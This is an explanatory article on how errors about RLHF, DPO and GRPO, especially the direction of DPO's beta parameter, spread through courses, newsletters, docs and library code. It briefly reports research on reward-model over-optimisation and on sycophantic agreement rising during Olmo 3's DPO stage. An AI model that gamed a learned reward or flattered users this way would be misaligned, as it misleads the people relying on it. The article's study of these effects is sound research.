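# How misconceptions about alignment training methods spread through tutorials and code

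## What are preference-training methods, and where do practitioners learn them?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which responses are better. This stage comes after pre-training, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good example answers. Developers rely on preference training to make models helpful and polite and to stop them assisting with harm, so it is important to AI alignment. The main methods here are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

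Practitioners learn these methods from research papers, courses, newsletters, library documentation and other people's code. Some of this material describes a method backwards or shortens it so much that it misleads, and some of the code computes something different from the published formula. Practitioners need a working knowledge of what the methods do to recognise these errors.

### Policies, preference pairs and drift

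A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training changes the policy by making some responses more likely and others less likely.

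Preference-training methods use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Practitioners call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, the *DPO Trainer* page in Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, gives the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" as chosen and "green" as rejected. Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook and a lecture course on RLHF, notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that in most of the popular datasets a strong model, rather than a person, judges the responses. For part of the training data for Olmo 3, an open model, the developers took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, without judging individual pairs.

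Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before preference training. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and it gives them a fixed point from which to measure how far the policy has drifted. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

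Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

The divergence depends on the order of the distributions. Measured from the reference to the policy, it is 0.51 for the same pair. The gap between the two directions grows as the policy becomes more extreme. If the policy always answers yes, the divergence from policy to reference is 0.69, but the reverse is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to an answer that is possible under the reference. RLHF uses the policy-to-reference direction, which Lambert says in *Lecture 10* penalizes a policy for putting probability where the reference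 would not. Real models have far too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from sampled text, and there is more than one formula for this estimate.

### The RLHF objective and the reason for its penalty

Classic RLHF has three steps. Developers collect preference pairs. They train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. Then they let the policy generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy towards higher scores with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective of that last step. In compact form, the policy should make this quantity as large as possible:

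$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The goal is to find the policy whose responses get the highest average reward after subtracting β (beta) times the policy's divergence from the reference model. Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses to them, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses.

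The penalty is subtracted because the reward model is an approximation, learned from a limited number of comparisons and most accurate on text like the text it was fitted to. Far from that text, optimisation can produce bad responses that score well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising too hard against a reward model harms a policy. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. In the reinforcement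 learning runs, the gold score fitted the curve $d\,(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants $a$ and $b$ varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores.

In the same study, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that the result could be sensitive to their settings. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. The experiment does not support that, because at equal distance the runs with a penalty had the larger gap between proxy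 and gold scores. Limiting drift is a sound reason to use a penalty, but the claim that a penalty makes a given amount of drift safer is shakier.

### DPO and GRPO

RLHF with PPO is heavy machinery. Cameron Wolfe, a research scientist at Netflix who writes a newsletter on AI research, counts four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which predicts future reward. Wolfe, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, also lists the cost of generating fresh text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers could skip most of this and train on the preference pairs directly, with a loss of the kind used for classification:

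$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } s_w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training lowers its average over all the pairs. The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). For each response, $s$ ($s_w$ or $s_l$) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model, and β times $s$ is its implicit reward. The difference $s_w - s_l$ is the log-ratio margin, which measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

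When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, the margin becomes 5. With β at 0.1, the paper's default, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss drops to 0.47. This is the same β as in the RLHF objective, and a larger value still keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the two methods share a solution if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

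GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has no value function. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each score $r_i$ relative to the group, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If 8 of 16 answers to a maths problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a response's probability, and the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective rather than part of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning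 model trained this way, gives a group size of 16 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising its benchmark scores.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

The leading published recipes now rely mostly on online reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates its own responses during training. The reward often comes from a program that checks an answer or runs a test. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose such rewards because every training prompt could be checked unambiguously, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might overwhelm the signal. Their final stage uses a variant of GRPO.

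Checkable rewards have also weakened the case for the KL penalty. Lambert considers them much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, and points out that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty and that those of the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, train without a reference model. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped to develop, however, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

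DPO has a smaller but steady role. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", arguing that most labs have the engineers to run methods with a higher ceiling. It is common in small-scale work and as a short stage between imitation and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as typical. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a small model, uses a single pass of DPO followed by repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) puts two DPO stages first, because reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach a model its own identity or an output format. The practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends the same order so that taste and safety are in place before reinforcement learning optimizes for task reward,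 since otherwise the model will lose some politeness or a guardrail in exchange for a few points of completion rate.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled at the DPO stage. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. The choice of preference pairs explains at least part of it, and nothing suggests that a misunderstanding of DPO caused it. Still, the result means that mistakes in a short middle stage of training could affect the finished model.

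### Where practitioners learn them

The DPO paper contains a derivation and, in an appendix, a Python function with a seven-line body. Teachers have reused this code freely. Lambert's chapter on DPO takes its loss from the original implementation, and Wolfe reprints the function in the newsletter.

Few people need to write even seven lines, because open-source libraries supply the methods. TRL comes from Hugging Face, verl from ByteDance and torchtune from the PyTorch project, while OpenRLHF has no company behind it. A user picks a method by name and sets a few numbers. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced how methods get into seven such libraries, not including torchtune. Of 1,598 papers proposing a general reinforcement learning method between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 had their methods added to any of the seven. But adoption can be fast. TRL included GSPO,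 a relative of GRPO, three days after its paper appeared.

Pan also looked at who wrote the 70 separate first implementations of the methods that reached three or more libraries. Named people outside the author list of the method's paper wrote 40, the paper's authors wrote only 6, and most of the rest came from accounts that Pan could not identify. Practitioners therefore often run code based on someone else's reading of the paper. Parameter names also differ between libraries. For example, the upper clipping limit is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL.

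Users learn what the settings mean from documentation. Hugging Face's page on DPO shows how to start a training run in a few lines, with β set to 0.1 by default, and lists fifteen variants of the loss that a user can select by typing a word. Much of its text on individual settings comes from docstrings, the notes programmers attach to functions and settings in the source code, so a programmer's one-line comment can become the official explanation.

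Courses and newsletters explain the mathematics more gradually, and the different sources direct readers to one another. Wolfe recommends TRL's DPO trainer as one of the easiest ways to begin, and the trainer's documentation has a badge for a Hugging Face course.

Practitioners can also use preference training without seeing the training code. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's paid interface, choosing β, the number of passes and a learning-rate multiplier, while OpenAI ran the code. Coding assistants can hide even more of the process. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents choose data and launch training runs themselves. In one case study, the agent, Kimi K3, doubled the number of demonstrations per problem and left the default training recipe unchanged, and its validation score rose from 60 to 63 out of 150. That was imitation training, but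 an agent can also leave a default preference-training recipe unchanged, including any mistakes in it.

### Three kinds of error

Errors in this material fall into three kinds, and the evidence of harm differs greatly between them. Faulty code runs the wrong computation even when its user understands the method, but someone who has read a wrong explanation may still run correct code.

An *inverted explanation* reverses a sign, an order or the direction of an effect. The DPO paper contains one. Its main text gives the loss as printed above, chosen minus rejected, but the appendix that derives the gradient starts from a loss with the two swapped. Minimising that loss would train the model to favour rejected responses. The error carries through to the appendix's final formula, which gives most weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, whereas the formula in the main text gives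 most weight to those ranked wrongly. The paper's code and the derivation in Lambert's chapter both have the right order, so the misprint probably did little more than confuse some readers.

An *oversimplified explanation* is true in a sense but omits something the reader needs. Wolfe names a common one, that DPO removes the reward model. DPO does remove the separate reward model, but the policy and the reference model together still assign an implicit reward to every response, and training fits that reward to the preference pairs much as it would fit an ordinary reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, avoids this problem by writing "no separate reward model".

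*Code that departs from the formula* computes a different quantity from the one the paper defines. Wolfe's newsletter explains KL divergence correctly, then lists several lines of Python as options for estimating it. One of them takes the absolute value of the difference in log-probabilities. In the yes-or-no example, averaging the plain differences over the policy's answers gives the KL divergence, 0.37, while averaging the absolute values gives 0.69. The average of absolute values still measures drift and might serve as a penalty, but a β tuned for one quantity would not carry over to the other.

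## What does β do in DPO, and why is the opposite easy to believe?

At the optimum of DPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The opposite claim appears in research papers as well as teaching material. *SP²DPO* (2026), a paper on setting β separately for each preference pair, associates larger values with "stronger updates" and smaller ones with "tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". The mistake is easy to make because β multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss, which can make a larger β move the policy faster early in training.

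### From the objective to the optimal policy

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is itself an average over the policy's own responses, so the reward and the penalty fit under one average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, without changing which policy is best:

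$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the sum of all these products, Z(x), so that the results add up to one. This gives a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

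The quantity to minimise equals the KL divergence of π from π\*, minus log Z(x). The policy has no effect on Z(x), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. Lambert derives this in full in the chapter on DPO.

In this formula β divides the reward. When β is large, r/β is close to zero, so the factor exp(r/β) is close to one for every response and the policy barely departs from the reference. When β is small, modest differences in reward produce enormous differences in that factor. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the same formula to image generators, draws the same conclusion and adds that a large β limits the gain in reward.

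For two responses A and B to the same prompt, taking logarithms and subtracting removes Z(x). The log-ratio margin of the optimal policy, written m\* from here on, is then simply the difference in reward divided by β:

$$m^* = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

### A worked example

Suppose many labellers compare A with B, and 80% prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8, so the rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The optimal margin, which is the increase in the log-odds of A over B from the reference model, is ln 4 divided by β. At β = 0.1 the margin is 13.9, which multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. At β = 0.5 it is 2.8, which multiplies them by 4², or 16.

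The DPO loss also implies that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The loss treats σ(βm) as the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A, and training fits that prediction to the labels. If 80% of the labels favour A, the prediction matches them when βm = ln 4, so a larger β requires a smaller margin m and less change in the model's probabilities. If the margin grows past that point, the 20% of labels that favour B outweigh the others in the gradient, and training reduces the margin again.

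The next table assumes that A and B are the only possible responses and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5.

| β | Optimal margin | Odds of A over B | Probability of A | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.999999 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 1.3 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

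Four in five labellers preferred A, and the rest preferred B. At β = 1 the policy gives A and B in those same proportions, but at β = 0.1 it gives A almost every time.

These comparisons hold the scale of the reward fixed. Doubling both the rewards and β would not change r/β, so the optimal policy would stay the same. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes DPO's β as the KL coefficient divided by the amount of noise in the labellers' judgements, and points out that preference data can identify only the ratio. The usual derivation sets the noise to one. β = 0.1 is therefore not a tight or loose setting in itself.

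### Why a larger β can move the model further at first

Training approaches the optimum in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines each step. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient for DPO, which for one pair is:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

A step along the bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight σ(−βm) is near one for pairs where the policy has moved the wrong way relative to the reference, and near zero for pairs it has already separated widely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. The remaining factor is β.

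At the start of training, m is zero and the weight is 0.5 for any β, so the first gradient is proportional to β. Kruzhilov confirmed this on Qwen3-4B, where the ratio of the first gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

With plain gradient descent, each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate, so a larger β moves the margin faster at first. If gradient descent acts directly on the margin in the 80% example, with a learning rate of 1, the first step moves the margin by 0.15 at β = 0.5 and by 0.03 at β = 0.1. After 50 steps the margins are about 2.5 and 1.4, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that the higher β moves the model further. The run with the lower β overtakes the other after about a hundred steps, but it needs more than 1,600 steps to come within 5% of its optimum of 13.9.

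Most people who train language models instead use Adam or a close variant, such as AdamW, which is TRL's default. Adam divides the recent average of each parameter's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size. If a larger β makes every gradient five times bigger, both quantities grow fivefold and the step stays the same. The cancellation is not exact because Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the denominator, but this matters only when gradients are very small. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training the constant halves the step when β is about 0.00001 for one model and 0.0000007 for another. The cancellation is practically complete when β is between 0.01 and 0.2, a normal range for DPO.

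Without the larger initial gradients that a high β gives, the weight on each pair, which shrinks as its margin m grows, matters more. This weight falls from 0.5 at zero margin to 0.1 when βm reaches ln 9, or about 2.2. That takes a margin of 22 at β = 0.1 but only 4.4 at β = 0.5, so a pair stops contributing much after far less movement when β is high. Adam weakens this effect compared with plain gradient descent because it also enlarges gradients that have shrunk, but pairs with wide margins still count for less than pairs the policy ranks wrongly.

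*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if β is too large, the logistic function saturates and the gradients vanish. It also warns that if β is too small, the weak constraint would let the model change a lot, but the gradient is too small to produce that change in a reasonable time. The second warning fits plain gradient descent, but with Adam it applies only when β is thousands of times smaller than the guide's suggested tuning range of 0.05 to 0.5.

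### When every label agrees

In the 80% example, the margin stayed finite because some labellers preferred B. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no disagreement. The loss for such a pair, −log σ(βm), keeps falling toward zero as the margin m grows. If the model can widen every margin at once, no β gives a finite optimum, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer limits the drift.

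When the labels for a pair are unanimous, DPO sets no finite target for the margin m, so its growth is limited by the length of training, the learning rate and conflicts between pairs that pull the same parameters in different directions. β still affects how far a run gets, because a predicted preference of 99% needs a margin of 46 at β = 0.1 and 9.2 at β = 0.5. Conservative DPO (cDPO) restores a finite target by assuming that some fraction of the labels are wrong. If that fraction is 20%, the gradient vanishes at σ(βm) = 0.8, so even a pair with a unanimous label has a target margin of (ln 4)/β.

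Even a finite margin does not determine the KL divergence, because a pair constrains only the two responses in it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking it below. For any β, the loss is the same whether the policy splits its probability between those two responses or moves nearly all of it to the third, which is in neither comparison. Lambert's statement that β explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO is therefore too strong.

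The lack of a finite optimum also matters for the common claim that DPO ignores the reference model as β tends to zero. The claim is true of the optimal policy. As β shrinks, exp(r/β) outweighs any difference in the reference probabilities, and the policy concentrates on the response with the highest reward, however unlikely the reference model made it (provided its probability was not zero). The claim is also true of a rescaled loss. Kruzhilov subtracts the constant ln 2 from the DPO loss, divides by β and lets β go to zero, which leaves −m/2. The reference model contributes only a constant to m, so it does not affect the gradient.

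In ordinary DPO, a tiny β can leave the model close to the reference model. At β = 0 the loss is ln 2 for every policy, so there is nothing to learn. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with TRL and AdamW, runs with β at one millionth or below stayed near the reference, while a run at 0.001 moved clearly away.

In the DPO loss, β multiplies the policy and reference terms equally, so it doesn't set the weight of the reference model relative to the policy either. In *Continued musing on DPO*, Kyunghyun Cho gives each term its own coefficient. Removing the reference from the loss means setting its coefficient to zero while keeping the policy's. Cho also suspects that DPO owes some of its success to luck and tuning, including early stopping, rather than to its theory.

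### Misleading names and misleading logs

Raising β in DPO brings the optimal policy closer to the reference distribution. That policy is proportional to the reference distribution times exp(r/β), so β divides the reward r, as a temperature would, and a higher β weakens the reward's effect. People often call β a temperature, which users of language models know as the setting that makes generated text more varied, so a higher β may sound like more freedom to move away from the reference.

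β multiplies the margin in the loss, so it acts as an inverse temperature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes both roles and notes that a larger β makes the logistic curve in the loss sharper. *SP²DPO* also notes this sharpening, but infers that a larger β makes the updates stronger and anchors the model less. That inference is wrong at the optimum, because a sharper curve reaches the same predicted preference at a smaller margin.

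Calling β a "strength" can suggest opposite effects, depending on what is said to be strong. "Strength of the KL constraint" correctly suggests that a higher β makes the model change less. Hugging Face's documentation describes the same number as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". This fairly describes the factor in front of the gradient, but a reader would naturally expect a stronger preference signal to change the model more.

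Training logs can reinforce the mistake. TRL reports reward margins, which are multiplied by β. A log-ratio margin of 10 appears as 1 in a run with β = 0.1 and as 5 with β = 0.5, so the model with the higher β seems to have learned more even when both have moved equally far.

The loss doesn't measure drift any better, because it also depends only on the product of β and the margin. Kruzhilov ran plain gradient descent twice on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. The first run used a β of 0.01, and the second doubled β to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The final validation losses were nearly identical, at 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence per token was 0.81 in the first run and 0.28 in the second. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

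### The same letter in other losses

TRL keeps a setting called `beta` when users switch from DPO to related losses, but the setting does not have the same effect in each. In the next table, m is again the log-ratio margin. SimPO uses no reference model, so d is the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token under the policy alone. The user chooses the target γ.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Where the pair stops pulling | Size of the gradient at the start |
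|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | never | β/2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βm) | m = 1/β | β |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | m = 1/(2β) | 1/β |
| SimPO | −log σ(βd − γ) | never | β σ(γ − βd) |

The hinge loss and IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) have finite target margins even when the labels are unanimous. At β = 0.1, the hinge loss stops at a margin of 10 and IPO aims for 5; at β = 0.5, the targets are 2 and 1. A larger β therefore means less movement in both. Under plain gradient descent, a larger β makes early movement faster with the hinge loss but slower with IPO, because IPO's first gradient shrinks as β grows. The reasoning that makes the inverted account plausible for DPO would therefore lead to the correct conclusion for IPO, that a larger β means less movement.

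Even "IPO with β = 0.1" doesn't fully specify the loss. In their 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues write it as (βm − 1)², which makes the target for m 10 instead of 5 and makes the first gradient grow with β. Code that averages log-probabilities over tokens also changes what the target means.

In SimPO, β cannot control the distance from the reference model, because the loss doesn't include one. Training usually starts from the same model that DPO would use as its reference, so a low learning rate or a short run can still keep the policy close to it. β scales the difference in log-probability before the loss compares it with γ, and there is no particular reason to expect a value that works in DPO to work in SimPO.

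### Measured drift and measured quality

The same 2024 study measured how β affects drift in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 92,000 preference pairs and tested seven values of β with three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss). Their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients much as Adam does. The KL divergence after one pass through the data clearly depended on β under all three losses, and runs with a looser constraint drifted further.

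β did not determine the drift alone, however. At the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones, and IPO generally drifted less than the other losses. Quality, which the researchers measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Most of the runs with a loose constraint did best after only a quarter of the data.

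Kruzhilov's more recent sweep covers 14 values of β and shows where the relation reverses. These runs trained Qwen3-4B on a human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer3, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. A selection of the results:

| β | KL from reference, per token | Mean log-ratio margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
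| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12 |

From β = 0.0025 upwards, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference. The KL divergence fell about a hundredfold between 0.0025 and 0.3, though the result at 0.3 comes from a single run, and most other values had more than one. Below 0.0025, a larger β moved the policy further from the reference, so the inverted account correctly describes that range.

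Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model. Training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient, βσ(−βm), drops below some tolerance τ, which gives a final margin of

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start, so the model hardly changes. The margin peaks when β is about 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. The estimate of τ for this sweep is about 0.0006. It comes from the same data it is used to explain, so the good fit is not an independent test.

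In this model τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the peak moves when the learning rate changes. If the model still held at a learning rate about 36 times lower, the peak would shift from a β of just under 0.003 to 0.1, DPO's usual default. A practitioner using plain gradient descent with a low learning rate could then see the inverted relation at ordinary values of β. Adam largely removes this effect, which is consistent with the RMSProp results.

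Studies that report quality without measuring drift are harder to interpret. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe the direction of β's effect correctly and find that its best value depends on the data. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pairs of dialogue responses that were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered its win rate from 42% to 33%. When they widened the quality gap by replacing the rejected responses with ones from a weaker model, a higher β improved the results. Their explanation is that close pairs are informative enough to justify larger updates, while a low β on pairs with a wide gap leads to overfitting.

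The β-DPO method adjusts β for each batch. It raises β when the batch's average implicit-reward margin is above a running average, lowers it when the margin is below, and filters out likely outliers. The win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β for individual pairs was less reliable. When 40% of the data was wide-gap pairs, a fixed β scored 29.2%, adjusting by batch scored 34.9%, and adjusting by pair scored 16.8%.

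A higher β can therefore produce a better model by keeping it closer to the reference model. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), a study of document retrieval for medical insurance approvals, reports that DPO became steadily more accurate as β rose, reaching 92% at β = 3. It attributes the improvement to the policy staying closer to a well-trained reference. That fits the theory, but accuracy alone cannot confirm it. Someone who believed that a higher β strengthens preference training could read the same result as proof that stronger preference training works.

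*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) treats larger values of β as more "alignment pressure". The study trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. It reports preference margins and scores on small sets of test questions, but not KL divergence. For Mistral-7B, the preference margin was 1.4 at the lowest β and 8.3 at the highest. If these margins include the factor β, as they do in TRL's logs, the corresponding log-ratio margins are 2,800 and 83, and the model moved much further from the reference model at the lowest β than at the highest.

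Pollanen also reports that training at a high β did lasting damage. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored worse on logic than models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. But the first group also had twice as much training, which alone could have caused its lower scores. Comparing the first group with models trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would separate the two explanations.

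## Who has taught the inverted account of β, and was it corrected?

In the inverted account of β, a higher value moves the model further from the reference model. This account has appeared in a Hugging Face course, a newsletter, a training library's source code, two research papers and a long guide to AI agents. Only the newsletter has a known correction, which its author made after a reader objected.

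These cases come from searches for explanations of β. They show that the mistake reached prominent teaching material, but not how common it is, because anyone who searches for a mistake will tend to find it. Nobody seems to have counted systematically. The closest thing to a count is a passing remark by Kruzhilov, who calls the correct reading the "common KL-control interpretation" and cites the DPO and β-DPO papers for it.

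### A course with troubleshooting advice

Hugging Face's *a smol course* teaches people to align small language models. Around October 2025, its GitHub repository had 6,441 stars and 2,288 forks. A November 2025 copy of the course's DPO unit includes a table of settings that recommends a β of 0.1 to 0.5. The table gets the effect of β backwards, describing lower values as "More conservative, closer to reference model" and higher values as "Stronger preference alignment, risk of overfitting".

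The unit also gives advice based on the table. If the model becomes repetitive or loses general capabilities, the advice is to lower β, train for less time or use more diverse data. If alignment barely improves, the advice is to raise β, improve the data or train for longer. In both cases, changing β as advised works against the other two remedies. Someone who tries all three remedies for the first problem at once might see an improvement from the shorter training and credit the lower β.

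Suppose a model trained at β = 0.2 has become repetitive, and its developer retrains it at 0.1. For a pair on which 80% of labellers agree, the optimal log-ratio margin doubles from 6.9 to 13.9, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about a million instead of a thousand. The developer might not notice this in the training log, because the margin that TRL reports includes the factor β and is 1.39 at the optimum in both runs.

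The advice could work with plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, but the course's sample code uses TRL with its default optimiser, AdamW.

Hugging Face describes the course as "open and peer reviewed". Learners submit changes and exercises on GitHub, and others review them. By the time of the October figures, 88 people had submitted 180 changes, and 80 of these had become part of the course. Many people therefore knew how to propose a fix, but the table belongs to the second version of the course, and many contributors may have worked only on the first.

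### A correction in a newsletter

Wolfe's article on DPO originally defined β correctly and then misstated its effect in the same sentence. The sentence introduced β as the weight on the KL constraint in the RLHF objective, then said that "higher β values mean that the model is updated more aggressively". A larger weight penalises divergence more heavily, so a higher β should keep the model closer to its initial behaviour. A reader pointed out in the comments that the second half of the sentence did not follow from the first, and Wolfe agreed.

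The definition of β was enough for the reader to find the mistake, without the DPO loss or its gradient. The same check works on any explanation that introduces β as the weight on a KL penalty.

Wolfe changed "higher" to "lower" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The sentence still describes β as controlling "the strength of preference alignment". The words after that phrase now give the right direction, but a reader who remembers only the phrase could conclude that a higher β produces more alignment.

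### Vague and inverted documentation

In August 2026, the TRL documentation had a vague description of β and a clear, correct one on the same page. In the section on the loss, Hugging Face described β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", without saying what happens to the model when β rises. The list of settings, much further down, explained that "higher β means less deviation from the reference model."

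Through a badge at the top of that page, the same organisation's documentation directs readers to the smol course, which has taught the opposite rule. The badge refers to chapter 2, but preference alignment is unit 3 in the second version of the course. The badge therefore probably dates from the first version, and a reader who follows it may not reach the inverted table.

EasyDeL (2025), another training library, has a docstring that is harder to classify. It describes β as a temperature "controlling deviation from reference model" and adds, "Higher values make training focus more on preference matching." It never explicitly says that a higher β increases the deviation, but a reader will almost certainly conclude this from the two statements together. The same text appears in the help message for the setting, and both copies were still in the published source in June 2026.

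The docstring can be right if "preference matching" is taken literally, though few readers would take it that way. In the earlier example, where 80% of labellers prefer A, raising β from 0.1 to 1 limits how far the policy moves, which brings its choices closer to the labellers' proportions.

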